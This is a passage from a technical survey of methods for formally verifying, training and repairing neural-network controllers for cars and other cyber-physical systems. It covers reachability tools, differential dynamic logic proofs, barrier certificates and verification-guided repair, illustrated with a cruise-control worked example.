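| Navigation, robust network | 106 | undecided | – | 7.4 | – | undecided |
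| Quadrotor | undecided | undecided | – | undecided | – | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided | undecided | – | undecided | – | undecided |

By Akinwande and colleagues' count, CLIPPER solved ten of the twelve problems and CORA solved eight. These totals include problems whose property is false, where a tool only had to compute the reachable sets. CLIPPER proved the property in six problems and CORA in five, and CORA was faster on three of those. CLIPPER stores its sets as boxes, so its overestimate of the reachable states grows when a vehicle turns (the wrapping effect). This probably explains CORA's advantage on the unicycle and navigation problems.

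OvertPoly and OVERTVerify support so few problems mainly because their exact on/off encoding works only for ReLU units. CLIPPER needs only linear bounds on a unit, so it also accepts smooth units.

The times depend heavily on settings. CORA took 60.4 seconds for cruise control in the CLIPPER study but 4.8 seconds in the OvertPoly study, on the same model of processor. The OvertPoly study used the least precise settings that still gave a proof. The CLIPPER study used mostly settings from CORA's competition scripts, but lowered one for cruise control because the original value made CORA crash.

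### Why discrete-time proofs do not carry over

In these versions of the problems, the car moves in jumps. The forward Euler method computes each jump by assuming that the rates of change at the start of a step stay constant throughout it:

next state = state + step length × rate of change

For cruise control, the step is 0.1 s. If we ignore drag, the actual acceleration closes 20% of its gap to the commanded acceleration in each step, and about 89% in one second. In the continuous equations it closes 86% in one second, so the discrete model responds slightly faster.

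Longer steps can prevent the acceleration from settling. With a step of one second, the same rule turns an acceleration a into 2c − a, where c is the command. If a car started with zero acceleration and received a constant command of 1 m/s², its acceleration would alternate between 2 and 0 m/s² forever, while in the continuous model it would settle smoothly at 1 m/s².

A property can therefore hold in one version and fail in the other. Three competition tools proved the single pendulum's property for continuous motion, but Akinwande and colleagues found that it fails in the Euler version with the same 0.05 s step. Proofs can also be harder to find in one version. CORA proved the quadrotor property in continuous time but not in discrete time.

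A discrete-time proof also covers only the ends of the steps. To apply it to the continuous car, one would have to add a disturbance large enough to cover the Euler method's error at each step, and separately bound the motion between steps. The discrete cruise-control problem has no disturbance.

### Treating the whole drive as one function

Zhang and colleagues' tool, DeepNNC, works with the continuous equations and doesn't encode the units or the motion. It treats the state at a chosen time as a function of the starting state, and searches for that function's largest and smallest values by simulating the system from selected starting states.

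The search relies on a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how steeply the function can rise or fall. If a start at a leads to the value f(a) and a start at b to f(b), no start in between can lead to a value above

(f(a) + f(b))/2 + L·(b − a)/2

In the worked example, cars that start at 0 and 20 m/s reach 12 and 27.75 m/s after six seconds. Two cars whose starting speeds differ by 1 m/s never end up with speeds that differ by more than 1 m/s, so L = 1 is valid. The formula gives an upper bound of 29.875 m/s, so two runs are enough to prove that every car is below 30 m/s at six seconds.

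This proof needs a tight value for L. Applying the factor of 1.5 from Zhang and colleagues' general theorem at each of six steps gives L ≈ 11.4, and the same two runs then give a bound of about 134 m/s. With this L, the search would have to add starting speeds until neighbouring ones near the top of the range were about 0.4 m/s apart.

DeepNNC avoids such pessimistic constants by estimating L as the steepest slope between neighbouring samples, multiplied by a safety factor greater than 1. In the worked example, the first two samples give a slope of 0.79, so a safety factor of 1.2 would still leave the estimate below the true value of 1. Zhang and colleagues show that the estimate becomes large enough as the samples become infinitely dense. They also call the method sound whenever it stops, but this holds only if the estimate is large enough by then. Without a separate proof that it is, the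 result is strong numerical evidence but not a proof.

On six small test problems, DeepNNC was on average 37 times faster than Sherlock, 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0 and 768 times faster than ReachNN*. It works with any kind of unit, since it only needs to run the system. However, it nests the search over each starting value inside the search over another, so ten samples for each of four values would take 10,000 runs. For an aircraft problem in which six starting values range from 0 to 1, Zhang and colleagues analysed only values between 0.9 and 1. This showed that the controller is unsafe, but a proof of safety would have had to cover the whole range.

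### Working backwards from the unsafe states

An analysis can also start from the unsafe states and work backwards. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a forward analysis. The forward part computes sets that contain every state the system can reach in the first F steps. The backward part computes sets that contain every state from which the system might become unsafe within the remaining B steps. If no forward set contains an unsafe state, and the last forward set doesn't overlap any of the backward sets, the system is safe for all F + B steps.

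To prove that a vehicle reaches a goal, the backward analysis must find a set of states from which the vehicle is certain to arrive. The set can omit some of these states, but a single wrongly included state could make the proof invalid. FABRIC therefore generates a candidate set and uses forward analysis to check that every state in it leads to the goal.

Backward steps take a lot of computation because the earlier states could lie anywhere in the system's operating range. The solver has to start with that whole range, and the bounds on the motion and the network are loose over a range that wide. FABRIC computes a first box of possible earlier states, uses it as the new range and repeats. On the attitude-control problem, this made the final box about 200 times smaller.

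For the unicycle, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues replaced only the last three of 50 forward steps with backward ones. With their largest network, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds. FABRIC took 385 seconds to prove that the vehicle reaches its goal and 409 to prove that it avoids unsafe states, so the two runs together were still almost four times faster. FABRIC's two runs took about twice as long as forward analysis on the attitude-control problem, and FABRIC was also slower on the easy cart problem. Choosing the number of backward steps automatically is still an open problem.

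In the worked example, the unsafe states are speeds above 30 m/s. A car at 24 m/s or less cannot exceed 26 m/s a second later. From a speed v above 24 m/s, the next speed is 0.5v + 14, which exceeds 30 only if v is already above 32. Only unsafe states can therefore lead to an unsafe speed, so a single backward step proves that the car stays within the limit on drives of any length.

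## Proofs that hold for unlimited time

The shortest proofs for the worked example all use the same inductive invariant, "the speed is at most 30 m/s". The car starts within this limit, and whenever its speed is at most 30 m/s, its speed one second later is at most 29 m/s. The limit therefore holds on a drive of any length.

The argument has two parts, one about the car and one about the network. Since the next speed is v + a, any controller, neural or not, keeps the limit if it returns an acceleration of at most 30 − v at every speed v up to 30 m/s. The second part is an open-loop check that the network meets this condition, and it does. Up to 24 m/s the network returns 2, and the permitted maximum is at least 6. Above 24 m/s it returns 14 − 0.5v, which stays below 30 − v until the speed reaches 32 m/s.

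The verifier now analyses one copy of the network instead of one for every control step, and engineers who retrain the network only have to repeat this check. The verifier must compare each output with the input that produced it, which is why the check failed with plain intervals.

### A logic for programs and motion

For a real car, the argument about the car involves differential equations, and it has to cover the time between two decisions. Teuber and colleagues carry it out in differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for programs whose variables can also change continuously. Such a program consists of a few kinds of steps:

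| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := e | Set x to the value of e |
| x := * | Set x to any value at all |
| ?Q | Continue only if Q is true |
| x′ = e & Q | Let x change at the rate e, for any length of time during which Q stays true |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α; β | Run α, then β |
| α* | Run α any number of times |

The formula [α]P means that P is true after every possible run of α. The program α* repeats α any number of times, with no upper limit, so a proof of [α*]P guarantees P for unlimited time.

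Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the logic with a deliberately simple car. Its controller chooses the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds, and the position p must stay positive:

control: v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0)

motion: t := 0; p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T

claim: if T > 0 and p > 0, then [(control; motion)*] p > 0

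The control part is a control envelope, which describes all permitted choices instead of one controller. If the car is at p = 3 m and T is half a second, the envelope permits every velocity above −6 m/s. The motion may stop at any moment up to T, so the claim also covers the time between decisions, and the controller does not have to run at regular intervals.

The invariant is p > 0. After t seconds the car is at p + t·v, which lies between p and p + T·v. Both are positive, so the position stays positive. KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for dL, can check this proof and much harder ones, with a person guiding it.

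### From the envelope to a condition on the network

An envelope proof covers infinitely many controllers, but it does not show that a particular network is one of them. VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, adds this link in three steps:

1. Prove in dL that the envelope keeps the system safe, and note the invariant.
2. Convert the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the new command and is true only if the envelope permits that command. An existing technique called ModelPlex, developed for monitoring controllers while they run, does this.
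3. Search, with an open-loop verifier, for a state that satisfies the invariant and in which the network's command violates the formula.

For the simple car, the verifier has to show that p > 0 implies p + T·g(p) > 0, where g is the network.

The method rests on the following theorem. Suppose "start → [(envelope; plant)*] safe" has been proved with invariant I, and let C be the formula from step 2. If a sound verifier establishes that no input to g satisfies I while violating C, then "start → [(g; plant)*] safe" is also true. In this last formula, g stands for a small program that picks an arbitrary command and continues only if that command equals the network's output. The logic can then refer to the network without anyone having to reason about its weights in dL.

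The proof is by induction over control cycles. At the start, the system is safe and I holds. Suppose both are still true after n cycles. Because I holds, the verifier's result guarantees that the network's next command satisfies C. The envelope could therefore have issued the same command, so the dL proof already covers the next cycle. After that cycle, the system is still safe and I still holds. Every drive with the network is thus also a possible drive under the envelope.

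The theorem covers networks with smooth units as well as ReLUs. For ReLU networks and conditions built from sums and products, step 3 is decidable even though safety over unlimited time is not. This is because someone has already supplied the invariant, which no algorithm can find in every case.

### The braking-distance condition

Teuber and colleagues use car following as their main illustration, in a simpler form than the competition's benchmark. The car ahead drives at constant speed, and the following car's acceleration takes effect immediately. Let p be the gap and r the relative speed, which is negative while the gap is closing. The network sets a, the rate at which r changes:

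p′ = r and r′ = a

A positive a therefore means braking, and a = B is full braking.

A car that closes in at speed |r| and brakes fully needs |r|/B seconds to match the speed of the car ahead. Its average closing speed during that time is |r|/2, so it uses up r²/(2B) of the gap. Full braking can prevent contact only if

p > r²/(2B)

This is the invariant. It is not yet a condition on the network, because a command stays in force until the next decision, up to T seconds later. By then the gap is p + T·r + ½T²·a and the relative speed is r + T·a. The invariant must still hold with these new values:

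p + T·r + ½T²·a > (r + T·a)²/(2B)

Suppose that B = 8 m/s², T = 0.1 s, and the car closes in at 20 m/s. Its braking distance is 400/16 = 25 m. At a gap of 26 m, the invariant holds, but the network must not coast, because after 0.1 s the gap would be 24 m and the braking distance still 25 m. It has to brake at about 4 m/s² or more. At this speed, it may coast only if the gap exceeds 27 m. Full braking is always allowed. Here it reduces the gap to 24.04 m and the braking distance to 23.04 m, so the gap still exceeds the braking distance by 1 m.

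A check at the end of the period can miss a collision during it. With B = 100 m/s², a gap of 3 cm and a closing speed of 2 m/s satisfy the invariant. If the network sets a = 60 m/s², the cars touch in less than a thirtieth of a second. Yet the formulas give a gap of 13 cm at the end of the period, so the condition checked there holds. The envelope therefore also requires that the gap is already growing at the start, that it is still shrinking at the end, or that its smallest value in between, p − r²/(2a), is positive.

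Teuber and colleagues use signs inconsistently. A figure in their paper has r′ = a, while the dL formula has r′ = −a and describes full braking as a = −B. The conditions on the network's commands fit only r′ = a. The paper also prints the invariant with "≥", but a proof that the gap stays positive needs ">", because full braking ends with a gap of zero if the gap exactly equals the braking distance at the start.

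### Checking a curved condition

The invariant contains the square of the relative speed, and the condition on the command contains the square of the command and the product of the command and the gap. These terms arise because distance grows with the square of time under constant acceleration. Ordinary network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed logical form. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a tool, N³V, that translates the problem for an existing verifier and then corrects the errors introduced by the translation.

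N³V first adds piecewise-linear approximations of the curved conditions, using the OVERT method. For B = 100 and closing speeds up to 100 m/s, a crude approximation requires a gap of at least 12.5 m at speeds up to 50 m/s and at least 50 m above that. Any state that meets this rule also meets the exact one, but some states meet only the exact rule. For example, a car closing in at 40 m/s needs a gap of only 8 m under the exact rule, but 12.5 m under the approximation.

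The tool then divides the inputs into pieces that do not overlap and collects, for each piece, all the outputs that would be unsafe there, so the network verifier has to explore each piece only once. The car-following problem produces 20 queries, compared with 86 if every unsafe set of outputs needed its own query. In an aircraft problem, a naive translation might produce 39 trillion combinations, which N³V reduces to about 19,000 queries.

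The verifier returns every region of inputs in which the network violates the linear version of the conditions. Within each region, every unit either stays on or stays off, so the network is a single linear formula. N³V puts this formula into the exact, nonlinear condition and passes the result to an SMT solver. The solver has only two unknowns, the gap and the relative speed, however large the network is. If it finds no violation, the region was a false alarm. The combined procedure is sound, and it is also complete, meaning it reports a violation only if one exists. In the worst case, its running time still grows exponentially with the number of units.

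### Networks, run times and counterexamples

Teuber and colleagues trained one car-following network with two layers of 64 units and another with four. They set T to 0.1 s and the strongest braking and acceleration to 100, which in m/s² is about ten times gravity. The experiments therefore test the method and not a realistic car. Times are in seconds:

| Approximation of the curves | Two layers | Four layers | Four layers, retrained |
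|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 228 | 277 |
| Coarse | 47 | 87 | 124 |
| Medium | 53 | 300 | 70 |
| Fine | 92 | 139 | 102 |

A coarse approximation always helped, but a finer one sometimes made the analysis slower, probably because it creates more queries.

The original four-layer network gave unsafe commands for about 3% of its inputs. In one simulated drive, a wrong command at a gap of about 5 m and a closing speed of 25 m/s led to a crash, although full braking would have needed just over 3 m. After two more rounds of training that often started from such states, the network still failed at gaps below 8 cm. N³V proved it safe everywhere else, and a backup brake would have to handle gaps below 8 cm.

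The proof holds for unlimited time, but only for gaps to the car ahead of up to 100 m and relative speeds up to 200 m/s. The theorem lets the analysis ignore drives that leave the range on which the network was trained, so the network's commands are unverified outside that range.

For comparison, Teuber and colleagues gave time-bounded tools a small fraction of the states:

| Tool | Settings tried | Share of states | Result |
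|---|---|---|---|
| N³V | 1 | 100% | safe for unlimited time, 124 s |
| NNV | 4 | 0.009% | safe for 0.1 s, 711 s |
| JuliaReach | 4 | 0.009% | undecided |
| CORA | 10 | 0.009% | undecided |
| POLAR | 12 | 0.009% | undecided |

The comparison uses the 2022 versions of the tools. It also favours N³V, because the 124 seconds exclude the analysis of the car's motion, which a person had already done in dL. CORA and JuliaReach now prove the competition's cruise-control property within seconds, but only for starting speeds that vary by 0.2 m/s and a drive of five seconds.

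A time-bounded tool could in principle give an unlimited guarantee by showing that no drive leaves the invariant. Teuber and colleagues tried this with NNV, which cannot represent the invariant's curved boundary, so they had to start from a smaller set with straight edges. This left out the states near the boundary, where a wrong command is most dangerous. With one choice of settings, NNV then "verified" even the network that crashes. They also tried six general-purpose solvers on the exact condition, but none produced a result within 12 hours.

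The largest networks they analysed have 270 units and advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. For these, the researchers used an envelope that Jeannin and others had already proved in dL. With the other aircraft in level flight, the networks for two of eight situations passed in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed, and listing all their unsafe regions took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network. In another experiment, a network steered a simulated airship through gusts for 30,000 steps without a crash. N³V found that this network gives unsafe commands in large parts of its input space, but only very unlikely sequences of gusts would have exposed them.

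### Joining the two proofs

VerSAILLE produces one proof in KeYmaera X, which checks the envelope, and another in N³V, which checks the network. No program checks that both proofs refer to the same condition. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026), which Teuber co-wrote, reports that the two proofs are connected only by a pen-and-paper argument.

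There is a further gap between physical units and the numbers a network receives. Engineers usually rescale a network's inputs, for instance so that they all lie between 0 and 1, and the program converts the output back. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, therefore divide the proof into three statements:

- The whole system is safe if the controller meets a certain condition in physical units.
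- A network that meets the rescaled condition also meets the physical one once the conversions are in place.
- The trained network meets the rescaled condition.

Theorem provers are good at proving the first statement and network verifiers at proving the third, but neither kind of tool suits the second. Daggitt and colleagues call this the embedding gap, and their language, Vehicle, is meant to close it. A user writes the condition and the conversions once, in physical units. The compiler turns them into a training objective, queries for the network verifier Marabou, and a statement that an interactive theorem prover can use.

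### The wind-blown car

Their example adapts a problem by Boyer, Green and Moore, in which a car drives along a straight road while a crosswind pushes it sideways. The road is 6 m wide, so the car must stay within 3 m of the centre. At each time step, the wind speed changes by at most 1 m per step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 m. The network receives the current reading s₁ and the previous reading s₀, and returns a change y in the car's sideways velocity. The physical condition is that whenever both readings are within 3.25 m of the centre,

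−1.25 < y + 2s₁ − s₀ < 1.25

The term 2s₁ − s₀ equals s₁ + (s₁ − s₀), the current reading plus the latest movement. This is the car's predicted position after the next step if it keeps drifting at the same rate. The network must cancel this predicted offset to within 1.25 m.

The number 1.25 follows from the width of the road. Let p₀ and p₁ be the car's true positions at the two readings. In the next step, the car repeats its last movement, p₁ − p₀, plus the correction y and the change in the wind:

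p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + y + change in wind

Using the readings instead of the true positions adds an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 m. The car's next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 m from the centre, so it stays on the road. The next reading is then within 3.25 m, so the condition applies again, and the induction continues for as long as the car drives.

The network does not receive metres. The program converts each reading s to z = (s + 4)/8, which maps the range from −4 to 4 m onto the range from 0 to 1. The bounds of ±3.25 m become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the condition becomes

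2.75 < y + 16z₁ − 8z₀ < 5.25

This formula is hard to check by eye. If someone forgets the conversion and gives the verifier the bounds in metres, the result will be about the wrong inputs. Vehicle derives the rescaled condition automatically and converts any violation Marabou finds back to metres.

### What the theorem prover takes on trust

In the 2025 version, Vehicle exports its result to Agda, an interactive theorem prover. Agda receives the network as a function with unknown contents, together with the statement that it meets the condition. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until Marabou checks the new version.

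Daggitt and colleagues have since added three more provers, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved the wind-blown car safe for unlimited time in all four. The car in these proofs moves in discrete steps. For continuous time, the researchers used about 1,200 lines of Rocq to verify a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network must satisfy a condition that resembles the braking-distance rule. The drug already in the blood plus the peak that the new dose will cause must not exceed the safe limit.

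Komendantskaya (2025) names the general aim in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*. In proof-carrying code, an older idea from programming languages, a program and the proof of its correctness belong together. The neuro-symbolic version extends this idea to programs that contain neural networks.

So far, the theorem prover relies on Vehicle and Marabou for the network's half of the proof and does not check it independently. Komendantskaya notes that even network verifiers that are complete in theory have had bugs and rounding errors. One remedy is a certificate, a record of the verifier's reasoning that a much simpler program can check. Marabou can produce certificates, and Desmartin and others have written a checker in Imandra and proved it correct. As of 2026, Vehicle does not yet use these certificates.

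Vehicle also cannot yet replace N³V in the car-following problem. A user can write the braking-distance condition in Vehicle's language, but Marabou accepts only linear conditions, and the verifiers that handle nonlinear ones do not support the file format that Vehicle needs.

### What it costs to find an invariant

All of these proofs depend on a condition that a person had to find. The braking-distance rule is easy to derive because the car ahead keeps a constant speed and the brakes respond immediately. If the car ahead may also brake, the rule has to compare two stopping distances. Prebet and colleagues needed a new model and a new proof for a highway version in which the car ahead can brake.

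The competition's benchmark adds the lag between the command and the actual acceleration. An invariant for that car has to include its current acceleration, which the network does not receive as an input. A command would therefore have to be safe for every acceleration the car might have at that moment, and a network could fail the check just because it lacks this input.

The work on the envelope does not have to be repeated for each network. Teuber and colleagues used the same dL proof for all three car-following networks and would not need a new one after further training. Researchers are also trying to automate the search for envelopes and invariants. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) addresses envelopes, while other researchers train a second network to act as the invariant. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes this second approach as complementary to time-bounded analysis.

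An envelope that is too strict rejects safe networks. In the worked example, "never more than 2 m/s², and never a positive acceleration above 26 m/s" is a sensible rule that keeps the car at or below 28 m/s. The network fails this check because it returns 0.5 m/s² at 27 m/s, even though it also keeps the car at or below 28 m/s. Komendantskaya gives a far stricter rule for a simplified version of the car-following problem, in which the network must brake fully in every state that satisfies the invariant. This rule is safe, but it would reject any network that does not brake fully when the car ahead is 100 m away and pulling away. It suits her example because the network there only has to imitate a controller that always brakes. Prebet and colleagues recommend envelopes that permit as much safe behaviour as possible, although these need longer formulas and harder proofs.

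The invariant can also be too wide. Suppose the network in the worked example behaved as before up to 28 m/s but returned 5 m/s² at 29.5 m/s. The car would still be safe, because it never reaches that speed. The check would fail with v ≤ 30 but succeed with v ≤ 28, because a speed of at most 28 leads to another speed of at most 28. With v ≤ 27 the check would fail again, because the car does go faster than that. A failed check can therefore mean that the network is dangerous, that the envelope forbids something harmless, or that the invariant includes states the car never reaches.

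In car following, the envelope rules out very few harmless commands. Within the invariant, any command it excludes would, if held for the full control period, cause a collision or make one unavoidable. However, a network might give such commands only in states that the car never reaches under its control. If the network always keeps a distance of 50 m, for example, its behaviour at 5 m does not affect its own drives, but the check still covers that behaviour because the proof allows a drive to start at 5 m.

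For Teuber and colleagues, the main obstacle to further case studies was a shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time.

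## Training and repairing networks so that a proof exists

One answer to that shortage is to train the network in a way that makes a later proof easier, or to change an unsafe network until a proof succeeds. Ordinary training does neither, and a network that drives well can still be very hard to verify.

### Same driving, different proofs

Suppose the network in the worked example had two more units, whose effects cancel:

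a(v) = 2 − 0.5·max(0, v − 24) + 5·max(0, v − 10) − 5·max(0, v − 10)

The car drives as before. But linear bound propagation encloses each unit separately, so the two new terms don't cancel exactly in the bounds. For speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, the original network gave a next speed of at most 29 m/s. With the extra units, even the best choice of lines gives an upper bound of about 45 m/s, so the one-step proof of the 30 m/s limit fails. Splitting the speed range at 10 m/s solves the problem, because each new unit is then always on or always off within each part. But a large network can contain many groups of units that nearly cancel, and each group may need its own split.

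A proof can also fail because of states that never occur in training. Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, suggest three causes of a failed proof: states that are really unsafe, states that only the over-approximation adds, and states between two control steps. Ordinary training samples real states at control steps, so it can correct only the first kind.

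### Barrier certificates

To train for a proof, one needs a measure of how far the proof is from succeeding. A barrier certificate provides one. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state and, in discrete time, meets three conditions:

1. B is at most 0 at every starting state.
2. B is above 0 at every unsafe state.
3. If B is at most 0 now, it is at most 0 after the next control step.

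The condition "B is at most 0" is therefore an inductive invariant that excludes the unsafe states.

In the worked example, B(v) = v − 30 satisfies the conditions. The starting speeds of 0 to 20 m/s give values from −30 to −10, and every speed above the limit gives a positive value. From any speed of at most 30 m/s, the car's next speed is at most 29 m/s, where B is at most −1. The third condition allows B to rise at some steps, as it does from −10 to −8 when the car speeds up from 20 to 22 m/s.

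In continuous time, it is enough to check the boundary where B equals 0, since a continuous path cannot become unsafe without crossing it. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) therefore requires B to be falling there. In discrete time, B could jump from −1 to 1 in a single step, so the third condition has to cover the whole region where B is at most 0.

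### Learning the certificate with the controller

Zhao and colleagues represent B by a second neural network and train it together with the controller. They train both networks to reduce a loss, which is the sum of the violations of the three conditions at sampled states.

Suppose training on the worked example has produced the candidate B(v) = v − 27. At 27 m/s the controller returns 0.5 m/s², so the next speed is 27.5 m/s and B rises from 0 to 0.5, which violates the third condition. Training can remove the violation by raising the barrier to 28 m/s or by making the controller stop accelerating at 27 m/s. Nobody has to find the invariant beforehand, because training adjusts both networks at once.

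One of Zhao and colleagues' examples is a car that drives at constant speed and has to follow a straight path. The controller has five hidden units, and the barrier network has ten. The training data is a 256 × 256 grid of distances from the path and angles to it, so the method needs no simulated drives.

A loss of zero is not a proof, because the loss covers only the sampled states. If the samples in the worked example were whole-number speeds, a network that returned 5 m/s² only between 29.2 and 29.8 m/s would add nothing to the loss by doing so, but a car at 29.5 m/s would reach 34.5 m/s a second later. Zhao and colleagues therefore pass the trained networks to an SMT solver, which checks the conditions for all states.

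If such a check finds a violation, the obvious remedy is to add the state where it occurs to the training data and continue training. Li and colleagues point out that this approach usually needs a specially designed starting point and that the resulting networks may still be hard to verify.

### Putting the analysis into the training

Certified training, the alternative that Li and colleagues describe, includes the verifier's bounds in the loss. The trainer divides the states into boxes, bounds the violation over each box, and adjusts the weights to reduce these bounds. Linear bound propagation consists of ordinary arithmetic, so the trainer can compute the gradients of the bounds and use gradient descent. If a bound remains too loose, the trainer splits the box.

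In the network with the two cancelling units, the bound of about 45 m/s exceeds the limit by 15 m/s, and training adds this excess to the loss. Reducing both coefficients of 5 together lowers the loss without changing how the car drives. Once they reach 2, the one-step proof succeeds. For a simplified quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, Li and colleagues report that certified training produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

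Ordinary code around the network complicates this, because a tiny change in the weights can make the program take a different branch and the loss jump. Yang and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, addressed this problem for the kind of program that Christakis and colleagues had analysed. In their example, x lies between −5 and 5 and the network returns a number y between −2 and 2. If y is at most 1, the program sets z to x + 10, and otherwise to x − 5. The program is safe if z is at most 1, so the first branch is always unsafe and the second is always safe.

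The method treats the choice of branch as random. Three quarters of the range from −2 to 2 lies at or below 1, so the first branch gets a probability of 0.75. In that branch z can reach 15, which is 14 above the limit. If the loss measures this excess, it is 0.75 × 14 = 10.5. Training can reduce the loss by making a branch safer or less likely, and in this example it has to raise y above 1.

On five small test programs, each with three sizes of network, the provably safe portion after this training was between 70% and 100%. It was zero in 11 of the 15 cases with an extended version of DiffAI, an earlier method. But the new method samples paths through the program and can miss a rare unsafe one, so a low loss again requires a separate check.

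Wang and Zhu's tool, VEL, instead computes the loss from complete reachable sets. The loss is the largest amount by which any of the over-approximated sets violates the property, so a loss of zero proves that the property holds. Because the reachability analyser cannot supply gradients, VEL shifts the controller's parameters slightly in random directions, repeats the analysis, and uses the differences in loss to estimate which way to adjust them.

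This takes many analyses, and each one took more than 100 seconds even for a small network controlling a simple oscillator. Wang and Zhu therefore trained short if-then-else programs with linear formulas instead of networks. For a cruise-control problem close to the competition's, training and verification took 196 seconds in total, including 5.6 seconds for the final check. Seven of their 14 controllers needed no such training because the first proof attempt succeeded. The other seven had also performed well in tests, but their first proof attempts failed because of approximation errors.

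### The navigation benchmark

Set-based training applies a similar idea to networks. It replaces each training state with a small set of states around it and updates the weights based on the whole set. The ARCH-COMP competition includes a problem designed to show what this does for verification. A simple robot has to reach a goal in six seconds without touching an obstacle, with a new command every 0.2 s. One network learned from individual states and the other from sets. Both have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. Sasaki and colleagues report these results for 2026:

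| Tool | Standard network | Network trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | proved, 411.6 s | proved, 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | proved, 134.9 s, 640 pieces | proved, 22.5 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | no proof | proved, 7.6 s |
| immrax | – | proved, 32.6 s, 225 pieces |

CORA was about 180 times faster on the network trained on sets than on the standard network, which it could prove safe only by repeatedly splitting the problem. The "pieces" in the table are the parts into which a tool cut the start set. The comparison includes only one network of each kind, so it does not show how much the difference varies between training runs. But the network trained on sets was easier to verify for every tool that reported a result for both.

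### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

If a proof fails after training, retraining may correct the fault but introduce new ones elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes only selected commands. Unlike a bound built into the network's output, this method uses the failed proof to select which commands to change.

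The difficulty is that the command just before a crash is often not the one that caused it. For example, the car from the previous section, closing at 20 m/s, needs 25 m to brake, so once the gap is 24 m, only an earlier command could have prevented the crash.

The method, ReachECO, applies to controllers that divide the state space into finitely many boxes, called policy cells, and give one fixed command in each. Kresse and colleagues use differentiable weightless controllers, which learn by gradient descent but run as circuits of small lookup tables. The analysis never has to bound such a controller's output, because it can look up the exact command for each cell. ReachECO works as follows:

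1. Compute the reachable states one control period at a time, as a collection of boxes. Split the boxes at cell boundaries so that each has a single command.
2. Check whether any box leads to an unsafe state during the period, or ends it in a state already known to be lost, meaning that no available command can prevent a later violation.
3. If a box fails, search for other commands that keep it safe. One command may lead to several new boxes, and each of these needs a safe command of its own.
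4. If no command works, go back one control period and search again from there, now looking one step further ahead. Add regions where every command fails to the list of lost states.
5. Collect the safe options from all the searches and use a constraint solver to choose one command per cell that satisfies all of them. Prefer commands close to the original ones.
6. Apply the changes and resume the analysis from the earliest step they affect.

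Step 5 is necessary because two searches may require different commands in the same cell. If the solver finds no consistent choice, ReachECO goes further back in time. If it reaches the start without a solution, it returns "unknown".

Kresse and colleagues prove that every controller ReachECO returns is safe in the model for the period analysed. They also prove that the procedure always ends if the constraint solver finds a consistent choice whenever one exists. ReachECO can return "unknown" even when a safe controller exists, since the over-approximation may be too coarse or the search may have tried too few commands.

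### When the reachable set stops growing

ReachECO can also produce a proof that covers unlimited time. After each step, it checks whether the new boxes all lie inside those of the previous step. If they do, the boxes of every later step will too, so the analysis has found an inductive invariant without anyone supplying it.

In the worked example, this test never succeeds with exact ranges, because the highest speed keeps rising towards 28 m/s (27.5, then 27.75, and so on) without reaching it. A slightly coarser analysis, which rounds each range outwards to whole numbers, does succeed. The speeds at step 5 then run from 10 to 28 m/s, and from these the car reaches speeds from 12 to 28 m/s. The new range lies inside the previous one, so the proof is complete after six steps.

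### The cruise-control experiment

Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on the car-following model of Teuber and colleagues, keeping its unrealistically strong acceleration and braking. They trained five controllers and simulated 1,000 drives with each. The controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of their drives.

The analysis started from about 96% of the states in which the gap between the cars is shrinking and below a chosen maximum, and braking can still prevent a crash. Each run was limited to 200 control steps, or 20 seconds. The reachable set stopped growing within that limit in every run, so the proof for every repaired controller covers unlimited time.

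The run time depended mainly on the information ReachECO had about lost states. For gaps up to 30 m, verification and repair took 163 seconds on average when ReachECO recorded no lost states, and 29 seconds when it recorded them as it found them. With the exact braking-distance rule from the previous section, they took 3 seconds.

For gaps up to 100 m, a search without the rule had to look 11 or more steps ahead, which was impractical with 11 candidate commands. The search became practical when ReachECO tried only full braking as an alternative. The table compares the methods at this distance. "Average change" is on a scale from −1 for full acceleration to 1 for full braking.

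| Method | Given the braking-distance rule? | Time (s) | States with a changed command | Average change | Proved safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | 2 | 8% | 0.036 | yes |
| Reachability analysis and retraining | yes | 25 | 97% | 0.324 | yes |
| N³V and retraining | yes | 1,760 | 48% | 0.036 | yes |
| N³V and local patches | yes | 88 | 1% | 0.003 | not checked |
| ReachECO, full braking only | no | 19 | 13% | 0.057 | yes |
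| STLGym retraining | no | 47 | 41% | 0.151 | no |

N³V is Teuber and colleagues' tool. STLGym retrains a controller with a reward for keeping its distance. The rows for these two tools are for ReLU networks, so they start from different controllers than the other rows. The times for the two methods without a proof cover only the repair. The local patches changed the fewest commands, partly because the network they repaired was safer to begin with, but N³V cannot analyse a network with such patches. ReachECO changed far fewer commands than retraining with N³V, although the average change was the same.

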